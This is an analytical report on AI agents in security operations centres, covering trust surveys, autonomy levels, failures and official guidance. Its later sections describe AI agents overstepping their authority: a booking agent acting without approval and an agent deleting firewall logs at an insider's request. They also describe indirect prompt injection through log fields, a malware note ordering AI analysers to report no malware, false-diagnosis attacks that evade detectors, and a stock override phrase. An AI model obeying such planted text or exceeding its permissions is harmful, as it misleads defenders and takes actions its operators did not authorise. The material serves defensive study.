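A different weakness of the preprint is its yes-or-no question about delegating actions, which an analyst cannot answer accurately if they would let an agent lock a clerk's account but not isolate a payment server.

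### What the gap between 84% and 22% means

In Strike48's May survey, 84% of respondents agreed that agents should do tier 1 work, while 22% were ready to fully automate even its most basic tasks. Strike48 presents the 62-point difference as a gap between what leaders believe and what they will deploy.

Sampling error can't explain a gap of that size. For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error for a share p is

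1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 22% of 100 people, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. For the 84%, the margin is about 7 points. These margins only account for random sampling error. Online surveys usually recruit people who are willing to take part, often for payment, as Omdia did for Google. If people who already have an interest in agents are more likely to accept, a larger sample will reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

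Not all of this gap reflects distrust. A manager who wants an agent to collect evidence and draft a verdict for an analyst to approve would agree with the first statement and, without contradicting it, say they are not ready for full automation.

The reasons leaders gave for not deploying agents more widely show distrust more directly. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 52% said they didn't trust the outputs enough to let agents act autonomously. Their specific worries were that an agent would do something unintended or harmful (71%), invent facts or give wrong answers (69%), or act on incomplete or incorrect data (57%). Nearly two-thirds (64%) had at least three such worries.

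Strike48 links the last of these to the finding that 84% of respondents had tools that couldn't reach all their log data. Strike48 sells a remedy for that problem, so it has a commercial interest in making this link. But the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, who had no such interest, also blamed missing context for unreliable output.

### Why deployment may not have doubled

The share of respondents with agents in use rose from 36% to 74% between Strike48's two surveys. If both samples were random draws from the same population, the margin of error on this 38-point rise would be about 10 points, and adoption would clearly have risen sharply in six months.

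The May and November respondents came from different populations. According to Strike48's *2026 State of Agentic Security*, the 100 in May were CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors at large and mid-sized organisations. The 534 in November were security and IT leaders at organisations with at least 200 employees and a security operations function. IT leaders may count different things as agents than security leaders do, and requiring a security operations function excludes organisations with little use for agents.

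Differences like these can change the result. In the Google survey, 37% of SOC teams with more than 25 full-time staff had agents in production, compared with 24% of smaller teams. A second sample with a larger share of large teams would therefore show growth even if no team had changed anything. But team size alone couldn't produce a rise of 38 points, because switching from only small teams to only large ones would add just 13.

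Strike48 also describes the 36% in two different ways. Its press release refers to organisations with agents in production "for a single use case", whereas its own post on the same survey has "at least one use case". The second reading is more plausible, because the first would exclude teams with several uses and make the comparison with November meaningless. Another 34% of responses reported having run a pilot and 46% reported still evaluating products. The three figures add up to 116%, so some respondents evidently placed themselves in more than one group.

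Other surveys don't show a clear trend either:

- DeMattia and Gruber found 31% with agents in production in late 2025.
- Kohgadai reports that 40% ran AI in their SOC in August 2026, and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it.
- Dropzone AI's figure for AI in full production, from November 2026, is 39%.
- Darktrace found that 67% had agentic AI somewhere in their security products.

Darktrace suspects that some of its respondents misidentified the kinds of AI they use, and that executives and managers may be more easily swayed by vendors' hype. Respondents who count a chat assistant as an agent would raise the reported use of agents in any of these surveys.

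Adoption has probably grown, since vendors have been adding agents to products that SOCs already own, but the size of the increase is unknown. Measuring it would require surveying the same organisations twice with the same question.

### How much autonomy teams report

Owning an agent is different from letting it act. Three of the surveys asked about this, with different answer options:

| What the AI may do | Strike48, November | Prophet Security | Darktrace |
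|---|---|---|---|
| Act with broad freedom | 30% ("high or full autonomy") | 0% (full, unsupervised autonomy) | 14% (acts independently, including some remediation) |
| Act within limits | 23% | 30% for low-risk actions, 13% up to medium-risk ones | No such option |
| Act only through a person's approval or execution | 47% | 44% | 70% |
| Read or recommend only | No such option | 13% | 13% |

In the top two rows combined, the share that lets AI act without asking first is 53% for Strike48, 43% for Prophet Security and 14% for Darktrace. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys offered different answer options. A SOC whose agent quarantines suspicious emails by itself but asks before isolating a server fits Strike48's "within limits" exactly. In Darktrace's survey, the same SOC would have to choose between AI that acts independently and AI that needs human approval, and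 many such teams may well have chosen the latter.

The answers also don't show what respondents meant by "autonomy". A respondent could call an agent highly autonomous because it closes phishing alerts, even if it can't lock an account or isolate a machine. Strike48's 30% for high or full autonomy may therefore include teams that don't let agents carry out containment alone. That figure also covers only teams with agents, which were 74% of the sample, so teams allowing high or full autonomy were about 22% of everyone who answered.

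In Prophet Security's survey, 57% of respondents required a person to review each of the agent's verdicts before closing the alert, 40% had senior analysts check a sample, and 32% tested verdicts against labelled data or simulated attacks. The vendor's own accuracy figures were used by 19%, and 5% had no formal process. These categories overlap. If only respondents who already run AI answered the question, the sample was about 100 people, and the 57% figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

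A requirement for human review reveals little about how much analysts rely on an agent. At the university SOC, an analyst handled every ticket and still filed all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts unchanged. Prophet Security also asked AI users how often verdicts matched what an experienced analyst would conclude. Of those users, 30% said at least 90% of the time, 44% said 70% to 89%, and 22% said 50% to 69%. These figures are recollections or internal tallies of agreement, not measures of accuracy. Still, if the last group is right, its agents need frequent correction, so having a person check every verdict seems sensible.

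### Teams with one use and teams with several

In Strike48's November survey, 41% of teams that use agents for several purposes allow them high or full autonomy, compared with 8% of teams that use them for a single purpose.

The total follows from this split. Of all respondents, 49% had several uses and 74% had at least one, so teams with several uses make up about 66% of those with agents:

(0.66 × 41%) + (0.34 × 8%) ≈ 30%

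That average doesn't describe either group, and it could rise even if neither became more permissive. If the share of teams with several uses grew to 80% and nothing else changed, the average would be 34%, and journalists might report the increase as growing trust.

The groups may differ because of experience. A team might start with one agent, watch it handle phishing reports for half a year, then give it more freedom and add a second use. Tim Leehealey, president of Strike48, offers a related explanation. He says most teams begin with one agent and one long prompt, which fails on a real queue of alerts, while successful teams break the work into narrow jobs with fixed steps. His company sells software for doing this, but his advice matches the mixed designs that other vendors recommend.

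The causation could equally run the other way. Managers who trusted agents from the start would deploy them in more places and set looser limits, even if they had learned nothing from the first one. Or wide deployment and loose limits could both depend on money and staff. A large SOC with engineers to build controls can afford several agents and can more safely let them act.

Part of the difference between teams with many uses for agents and teams with few may come from the number of uses alone. Suppose respondents reported the autonomy of their most autonomous agent, and each use independently had an 8% chance of running with high autonomy. A team with six uses would then have a 1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 39% chance of at least one highly autonomous use, even if it trusted each agent no more than a team with one use does. Uses within one company aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but ruling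 it out requires asking about each use separately.

The Google survey has the same ambiguity. Of the 94 respondents whose organisations used agents, 69% expected agentic AI to improve their careers, compared with 41% of the others. DeMattia and Gruber conclude that people become more optimistic as they learn about and use agents. But people who were already optimistic may have pushed their organisations to adopt agents. Following the same people from before their organisation's first agent until a year after it would help to separate the two explanations.

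### Managers and analysts give different answers

Many figures on "practitioners' trust" come mostly from people who don't investigate alerts. In the Rapid7 survey, 41% of respondents were chief security officers or CISOs, 40% managed security operations, and 13% were security engineers. Only 3%, or about 15 of the 500 respondents, were threat hunters or incident responders. Rapid7 also compared practitioners with leaders, but even if it counted all the engineers as practitioners, that group would have only about 80 people and a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points.

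Strike48 surveyed only leaders, who are the right people to ask about budgets and permissions because they decide them. But a CISO seldom sees an agent's wrong verdict unless it causes an incident, while an analyst may see several in a week.

Darktrace published its results by role, which makes the difference visible:

| Role | AI acts independently | AI acts with approval | AI only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
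| CISOs | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

CISOs were twice as likely as threat analysts to report that AI acts independently. The gap is larger in the last column, where more than a quarter of analysts but almost no CISOs said their AI only makes recommendations. Darktrace suggests that leaders believe they have deployed the most advanced technology and that practitioners are more realistic. Analysts may also be unaware of automatic containment by tools used elsewhere in the company. Or the CISOs and analysts may have worked for different organisations, in which case both could be right.

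The same doubt applies to a survey of 500 security workers in the US and UK, conducted by the automation vendor Swimlane in August and September 2026. *SOC staffers generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* (Geller, 2026) reports that 74% of leaders called their AI deployment extensive, compared with 49% of practitioners. However, the two groups came from different organisations, as *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) points out. Swimlane's earlier report, *The Perception Gap* (2026), found that views also differ within management, with top executives three times as likely as managers to say AI was working as expected.

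SANS asked leaders and practitioners some of the same questions in separate surveys. Half of the 57 leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception because the wording was identical, but with so few leaders, the margin of sampling error on the 14-point gap is also about 14 points. Crowley reports a firmer result on staffing. Fifty-nine percent of leaders thought management paid close attention to hiring and retention in the SOC, compared with 32% of practitioners. That gap is too wide to be due to chance and has appeared every year the survey included the question.

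The Google sample is better for learning what SOC staff think. Security operations analysts were the largest group, at 29% of respondents, while managers were only 12%. DeMattia and Gruber found that 36% of 160 analysts and engineers worried about lacking the skills to manage AI systems, compared with 17% of 35 managers. With so few managers, the true gap could be from about 5 to 33 points. They also report that managers' biggest concern was trust. In the title of their opening chapter, they claim that 89% of CISOs are pushing to adopt agents faster, but the sample included no CISOs. Presumably the respondents were describing what they thought their own CISOs wanted.

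### Confidence by task and the experience of being misled

The SANS survey comes closest to asking practitioners about trust in the sense used here, because it divides confidence by task. Respondents could select every type of decision that they were confident in AI making without human involvement:

| Decision | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Ranking vulnerabilities | 40% |
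| Incident response | 37% |
| Triage and prioritising alerts | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

No task reached a majority. Bromiley highlights the low figure for confirming a threat, because every later step in a response depends on that confirmation. It is odd that respondents were more willing to let AI respond alone than to let it confirm a threat, since responding to a false alarm does harm. Some may have taken "incident response" to include writing reports and timelines, where an error matters less.

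Practitioners had reason for caution, as about two-thirds said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past 12 months, including 9% who said it had happened more than 20 times. Another 32% said it had never happened. These counts rise with how much a team uses AI and how carefully it checks for errors, so they can't be read as error rates.

The share of respondents reporting significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Wider use could explain much of this increase, even if the tools improved. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* subtracts the 63% from 100% and concludes that "only 37% say they actually trust AI", but respondents were reporting shortcomings, not saying whether they trusted AI. An analyst can find serious faults in a tool and still trust it to classify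 threats, and someone who reports none may not have used the tool enough to find any.

Few organisations collect the data they need to judge whether their trust matches the AI's accuracy. In the SANS survey, 25% of respondents tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% formally tracked its false-positive rate. The most common measure was time and cost savings, at 45%. Much of the confidence reported in these surveys is therefore based on impressions of speed and on the errors that people happened to notice.

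### Five conditions for more autonomy

Strike48's November survey asked what respondents would require before trusting agents with autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine lists the five most common answers:

1. Proven accuracy in their own environment over time (57%).
2. A full audit trail of every action and the data behind it (53%).
3. Technical enforcement that keeps the agent within its limits, as opposed to instructions telling it to stay there (46%).
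4. A precisely defined scope for each agent (44%).
5. A reliable way to undo any action (40%).

These conditions address different risks. Accuracy makes errors rarer. Scope and technical enforcement limit what an error can affect, and the ability to undo an action reduces the harm from an error, which is C in the rule for acting without approval. After an error, an audit trail lets the team find the cause and decide who is responsible, a question that worried practitioners in interviews.

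Respondents put accuracy first, though the last three conditions would matter most when accuracy fails. The order may reflect a view that trust depends on an agent's record, but it shouldn't be taken as a priority list for engineers. An agent with an excellent record can still misread a faulty update on 200 servers, and an undo function would then be more useful than the record. The 60% who didn't select reversibility wouldn't necessarily accept irreversible actions. People tend to tick the conditions that come to mind as obstacles, and someone whose agent can only quarantine emails may take reversal for granted.

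The Google survey supports the emphasis on evidence, mainly through the share of respondents who called each item critical. DeMattia and Gruber report that 46% considered "proven reliability and hands-on validation" critical for personally trusting agents with core tasks, compared with 38% for effective collaboration between people and agents and 31% to 34% for the rest. Adding those who called an item important separates the items less, because respondents had little reason to call any desirable feature unimportant. The combined share was 87% for reliability and validation and between 83% and 88% for every other item, including the availability of several specialised agents.

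Responses about explainability are less consistent. In the Darktrace survey, 74% of respondents said they were limiting AI's autonomy in their SOC until explanations improved, but 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind its outputs, so at least 63% said both. Perhaps they understand the reasoning well enough to review a verdict but not well enough to let the AI act on it unreviewed. Some may also have agreed with these statements because they made their organisation sound careful.

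Accuracy over time is also the hardest condition to meet, since so few SOCs track the attacks that their AI misses.

### Junior roles and lost skills

If agents take over tier 1 work, the people who do it now need other jobs, and future senior analysts need another way to learn. Strike48 found that 87% of leaders were redesigning their SOC because of agents. 49% were hiring for new skills such as automation and building detection with AI, 42% were retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise agents, 38% were moving them into investigation, and 30% were hiring more entry-level analysts.

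Prophet Security's respondents also expected tasks to change more than headcount. Kohgadai reports that 57% expected roles to shift without a change in staff numbers and 9% expected the team to grow. About a third expected a smaller SOC or weren't sure. These are forecasts by managers and colleagues, and the companies that ran the surveys have a commercial interest in their products not being seen as eliminating users' jobs.

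SOC workers are more concerned about entry into the profession. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to Swimlane's September survey, all of whom already used AI at work, expected first jobs to become harder to get. The job market was changing for other reasons too. SANS workforce research found that organisations were hiring experienced people to meet immediate compliance and capability needs instead of developing juniors. The share that named unclear career progression as an obstacle to hiring rose from 9% to 32% in a year.

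Opinions on skills were more favourable. In the Swimlane survey, 62% said AI had helped them build skills and 24% said it had limited them. Both effects can occur in the same SOC. A senior analyst who no longer copies addresses between browser tabs has time to learn threat hunting, while a recruit loses the routine cases that teach analysts what a normal login looks like. Results broken down by years of experience would be more useful than the total.

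Zorz reports that most respondents found their work more satisfying with AI, including most of those who said it was limiting their skills. A manager who relies on complaints or resignations may therefore not notice that AI is limiting employees' skills.

Swimlane's respondents named over-reliance as their greatest worry about AI, as had participants in Thurner and colleagues' interviews. Yet 92% of Swimlane's respondents were confident that they could spot wrong advice from it. Such confidence is weak protection, since analysts in Bono's trial accepted the agent's verdict on nearly half of the attacks it had wrongly labelled benign. Nobody tested Swimlane's respondents, who may be better at spotting such errors than Bono's analysts were.

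These results make the plan to turn tier 1 analysts into supervisors of agents look risky. Supervision largely means noticing when a plausible verdict is wrong, which is why the university SOC gave its agent only to experienced staff. One SANS survey respondent, whose team treats AI as a "digital intern" and checks its work, warned that people who stop using these skills won't have them when the AI fails. In that survey, 64% of organisations had a programme to prepare staff for working with AI. Bromiley notes that these programmes provide access to learning more than job-specific teaching, so they may not replace the practice that juniors used to get from the alert queue.

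## Reported failures and the limits set on autonomous action

Automated response can fail because a fixed rule misfires, an update breaks the software, or an agent draws the wrong conclusion from its evidence. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent the others.

### Failures of updates, classifiers and agents

Two of the best-known failures began with faulty updates. In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to mistake a core Windows file for a virus and quarantine it on a great many machines at once. The quarantine worked as designed, but the detection was wrong, and many Windows XP computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes didn't result from a threat detection, so requiring approval for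 containment wouldn't have helped. Releasing the update to a few machines first would have limited the damage.

Missed threats are harder to spot. Sophos has to keep checking a sample of alerts to know how often its classifier, a conventional model rather than an agent, wrongly closes them.

An agent caused the university SOC's tool to mistake background information about malware for an infection, but it had no power to act on that verdict. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case outside security in which an agent did act. An AI assistant reserved classes in an Australian gym's booking system further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The stakes were trivial, but an agent told to stop a suspicious login could disable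 a shared account that a whole department needs.

Published cases can't show how often agents fail in live response, because organisations have little reason to publish their failures. An account of a missed attack exposes weaknesses in the company's defences and may help customers sue. A wrongful lockout usually produces only a help-desk ticket. Even an honest after-action report may record that an analyst closed the alert but not that the analyst followed an agent's verdict. Most practitioners in the SANS survey said an AI tool had misled their team, so failures are evidently much more common than public accounts of them.

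In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later reported. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), triage by a language model flagged the intrusion, and agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The responders had first tried commercial models, but these blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the responders switched to an open-weight model on their own servers. The disclosure doesn't attribute any containment step to an agent or give an error rate for the analysis, so it is stronger evidence that responders relied on agents than that their trust was warranted.

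### How planted text reaches an agent

An agent reads logs, emails and file names as text, and attackers write some of that text. Anyone who requests a web page chooses the address in the request and the "user agent", a line in which the browser identifies itself. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists both as log fields that attackers control, along with DNS queries (lookups of internet names). *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds the names of files in cloud storage. A good logging system records all of this text accurately, so the attacker's words reach the agent.

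An attacker can use those words to give the model instructions, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives its instructions and its evidence in the same context and can't reliably tell them apart. In the accounts payable clerk's case, the attacker might name the forwarding rule so that it reads like a note from the IT department approving it. An agent that treats the note as genuine will return a benign verdict.

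Attackers have tried cruder versions. A malware sample that the security company Check Point reported in 2025 contained text telling any AI analysing the file to forget its previous instructions and answer that it had found no malware. Slides from the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference reproduce the text. LevelBlue, another security company, built proofs of concept in three services whose agents read log files. It reports that Microsoft, which owns one of the services, didn't consider the problem serious enough for an immediate fix.

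The harm that planted text can do depends on the agent's permissions. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour of Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists four kinds of harm: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, analyses that the agent can't complete, and tool calls that the attacker directs. If the agent is read-only, the attacker can direct only queries, though a query to an outside service can still leak data. If the agent can also lock accounts, an attacker who can't do so directly might get it to lock out the people investigating the attack.

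A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes such a case. An attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log shows only a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

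### An attack on agents that repair systems

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested planted text on agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. These agents read telemetry, meaning logs, performance measurements and records of requests, and then recommend or carry out a fix. The simulated attacker had no account on the system and knew nothing about the agent. The attack needed only a public website:

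1. The attacker's software sends the site faulty requests that contain a planted message. It might ask to follow a user whose "name" is the message, and the site then logs an error that repeats the name.
2. The faulty requests pile up until more than 100 errors within a minute raise an alert and start the agent.
3. The agent searches the logs for the cause and finds the message, which offers a false diagnosis and a harmful remedy.

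In one example, the message blamed the errors on outdated web-server software and recommended installing an upgrade from a source the attacker controlled. The agent adopted both the diagnosis and the remedy. It also looked up the server's actual version number, which the message hadn't mentioned, and included it in its report. This made the false diagnosis more convincing to anyone who had to approve the fix.

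Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, five for each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful remedies. The agent proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of trials, although the paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs rather than the 18 that 90% implies. Another language model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 runs found no mistakes.

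The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, so current models may resist it better than either. Its lowest success rate was 82%, on a hotel-booking application where the attacker could plant text only in records of web addresses, and the address format garbled it.

The researchers tried ten standard prompt injections, such as "ignore your instructions", three times each on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in just over half the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. The false diagnosis probably worked because it helped the agent with its task instead of telling it to abandon the task. It also consistently evaded three prompt-injection detectors, including one from Microsoft and one from Meta.

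Attack success rates can be far lower in other settings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which three common strategies each succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts: ordering the agent to break its rules, hiding an order in legitimate content, and impersonating someone in authority. The tasks were different, so the gap from 90% doesn't measure progress in defence. Even a 3.4% rate is worrying when attempts take little effort, because an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

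### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model. Before deployment, it sends a unique marker word through every public input it can find and records which log fields the word appears in. During operation, it replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so an agent can still tell that one user caused forty errors. When the researchers repeated the attacks against this defence, none succeeded, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. The defence can still fail if the setup misses a field or a log entry has no regular structure, and it doesn't protect an agent against a malicious tool.

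Pasquini and colleagues argue that their attack carries over readily to AI-driven SOCs, but they didn't test this. Their defence would be harder to use in a SOC. It works because text from users rarely helps to explain a broken server, but in a security investigation that text is often the evidence. If a label replaced the forwarding address in the clerk's mailbox, the agent would see that a rule existed but not that it sent invoices to a stranger.

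A partial solution is to let ordinary software look up the real address and give the model only the result. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* similarly supports checking text with fixed rules when software assembles the prompt, instead of relying on the model to notice a trick. But the model can't work out what a phishing email is trying to do if it receives only a few safe labels. Tests closer to SOC work have begun to appear. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers planted instructions and ways to mitigate them, and *NetInjectBench* (2026) covers agents that manage networks.

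Until such defences work reliably in a SOC, a team has to assume that an attacker will sometimes steer the agent, and has to limit the consequences.

### How long a trial has to last

A cautious team first runs the agent read-only alongside its analysts. The analysts decide without seeing the agent's verdict, and the team investigates every disagreement. The agent's mistakes do no harm at this stage, and the team learns how the agent handles local peculiarities such as nightly backups or Cloudflare tunnels. This trial misses any attack that both the agent and the analysts dismiss. It also can't show how carefully the analysts will check the agent once they see its verdicts.

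The trial has to include enough attacks to support a claim about missed ones. If an agent misses a share p of attacks, the probability that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 attacks without a miss, the team can therefore claim a miss rate below 1%. The number of alerts it needs to collect those attacks depends on the base rate:

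| Attacks caught without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Alerts needed if 1% are attacks | Alerts needed if 0.01% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 30 million |

A SOC with 4,500 alerts a day receives 30,000 in about a week. At ten minutes each, checking which of them were attacks would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one analyst's working time. At the lower base rate, the alerts alone would take almost two years to arrive.

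A clean record is also hard to achieve. An agent that misses 0.5% of attacks meets the "below 1%" claim, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 attacks without a miss. One miss needn't end the trial, but the team would then need about 470 attacks in total to support the same claim.

Because harmless alerts are plentiful, a team can show that an agent rarely disrupts the business long before it can show that the agent rarely misses an attack. The team needs a stricter limit on wrongful actions than on missed attacks, though, because an agent that wrongly locked an account on 1% of 4,500 daily alerts would cut off 45 people every day. To support a claim of fewer than one wrongful lock a day, the agent must handle about 13,500 harmless alerts, or three days' worth, without a wrongful lock.

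These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and future ones resemble them. Three hundred emails from one phishing campaign may provide little more evidence than a single case. If the vendor replaces the model, the old record becomes weaker evidence. Simulated attacks would supply the required number of cases faster, but the results would apply only to similar attacks. The trial also needs some alerts that contain planted text, because alerts without it can't show how the agent responds to it.

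### Permissions and approval

An agent's credentials set the firmest limit on the damage it can do, whether through faulty reasoning or a planted instruction. The software that enforces this limit should check every request, because an agent checked only at startup may keep access that the team has since withdrawn. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise against letting agents change their own privileges.

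An agent can still do harm with the permissions it has. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security updates has broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. Narrower permissions would have stopped it, but some risky powers are essential to the job. An agent that may disable any ordinary staff account can also disable hundreds of them, unless an hourly cap stops it. Permissions also don't help when the agent labels an attack benign.

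The team can require a person's approval for actions that are useful but harmful when wrong. The threshold C / (C + L) determines which actions these are, and the agencies recommend that designers or operators make this choice, never the agent. Approval stops errors that a reviewer can recognise. It also catches unusual requests, and the agencies want a person to review any attempt to delete logs.

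Human approval works less well when the error is persuasive, as with the planted benign verdicts in Bono's trial. The agent in the web-server example supported an attacker's diagnosis with true details. The approval screen should therefore show the records behind an order and who could have written them. A reviewer who sees that the recommended upgrade comes from the name of a nonexistent user has a fair chance of refusing it, and a much better chance than one who sees only the agent's summary.

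### Logs, rollback and withdrawal

An action log lets the team find out afterwards which queries the agent ran, what they returned, which order it sent and who approved it, but it doesn't prevent any action. With a record that links each claim to a tool result, a reviewer could have spotted the web address that the university's agent invented, because no result contained it. The tools should write the log, since an agent that can edit it could damage it. The joint guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs.

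Even a complete log can mislead, because the model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its choice, and a confused deputy's commands appear under a valid identity. Long investigations also produce so much repetitive text that, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn, it becomes hard to extract anything useful. Someone has to read the log regularly to catch problems before they lead to an incident.

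Rollback reduces the harm from a wrong action, so the agent can reasonably act on weaker evidence. The team has to test rollback, because isolating a machine may cut the connection the administrator needs to restore it, or the agent may disable the account that can undo its actions. The team can also roll back the agent itself to an earlier version if an update makes it worse.

Rollback cannot reverse all harm. Reconnecting a hospital's server doesn't make up for the hour in which staff couldn't read patient records. Rollback also doesn't help when the agent misses an attack, because there is no action to undo and the attacker already has the files.

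The last control is to reduce the agent's autonomy when it makes mistakes. After wrongly isolating a server, for example, it might need approval for isolations again but still be allowed to quarantine emails by itself. This prevents a known fault from repeating, and it can be automated. The joint guidance suggests rules that restrict permissions as soon as unexpected behaviour appears. But the control works only if somebody discovers the error. Wrongful lockouts are discovered quickly, so most restrictions will follow overreactions, and a team that applies the rule mechanically could make its agent more likely to miss attacks.

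The rule also needs a sensible trigger. An agent that is wrong once in 1,000 independent actions has a 63% chance of making at least one error in its first 1,000. If any error ended its autonomy, a good agent would lose it within that period more often than not. It would be better to set a tolerable error rate in advance for low-stakes actions and to treat a single wrong isolation of a critical server as grounds for review. The team also needs enough practised analysts to take the work back, and it may not have them if agents have done all the triage for two years.

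### What official guidance recommends

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from the same month, deals directly with security teams. NIST's 2025 incident-response guidance covers automated tools in general. They draw the line for autonomous action in different places:

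| Guidance | What may happen automatically | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Security tools may quarantine malware or move infected machines to an isolated network | Responders must still be able to choose containment steps manually |
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Actions with high impact or a high cost of error |
| Australian guidance on cyber defence, May 2026 | Narrow, reversible actions that the organisation has approved in advance | High-impact or state-changing actions |

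Disabling the clerk's account would be acceptable under the last row if the organisation had approved that type of action beforehand. But it also changes the state of a system, so it might need approval each time. It is doubtful under the joint guidance. Reading a finance employee's mailbox is a sensitive task, and a strict reader could conclude that an agent shouldn't investigate the case at all, which would rule out much of what vendors already sell. The joint guidance covers every use of agents, from purchasing to customer support, and the guide to cyber defence is probably a better fit for a SOC. Under that guide, AI would run several playbooks at once at machine speed, and people would oversee high-impact decisions.

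The two 2026 guides support nearly all of the six controls. They recommend minimal permissions, approval points, logging, rollback, and gradual increases in autonomy that the organisation can reverse after failures. Neither specifically describes a read-only trial beside analysts, but the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before production, under conditions that include noisy data, missing information and malicious activity. It warns that vendors' claims and demonstrations are not a substitute for this testing. It also suggests asking vendors how they prevent automation bias and who is accountable when the AI makes an error.

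Some of the advice looks weak against the attack on repair agents. The agencies recommend filters for prompt injection but acknowledge that input controls are only a partial remedy. The filters that Pasquini and colleagues tested missed the false diagnoses. The agencies also propose that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person join them for high-risk ones. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned log may well make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little assurance. A second check is more useful if it uses a source the attacker can't write to.

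The two 2026 guides overlap heavily with the conditions that respondents set in Strike48's survey. The Australian Signals Directorate's statement on the Hugging Face intrusion recommends more autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow, but neither the statement nor the guides give an error rate or a number of cases that would justify an increase. A SOC could therefore follow all of this advice and still give its agent more autonomy after one good month. Even if the agencies set a limit on missed attacks, most organisations could not tell whether their AI met it, because few track the attacks it misses.
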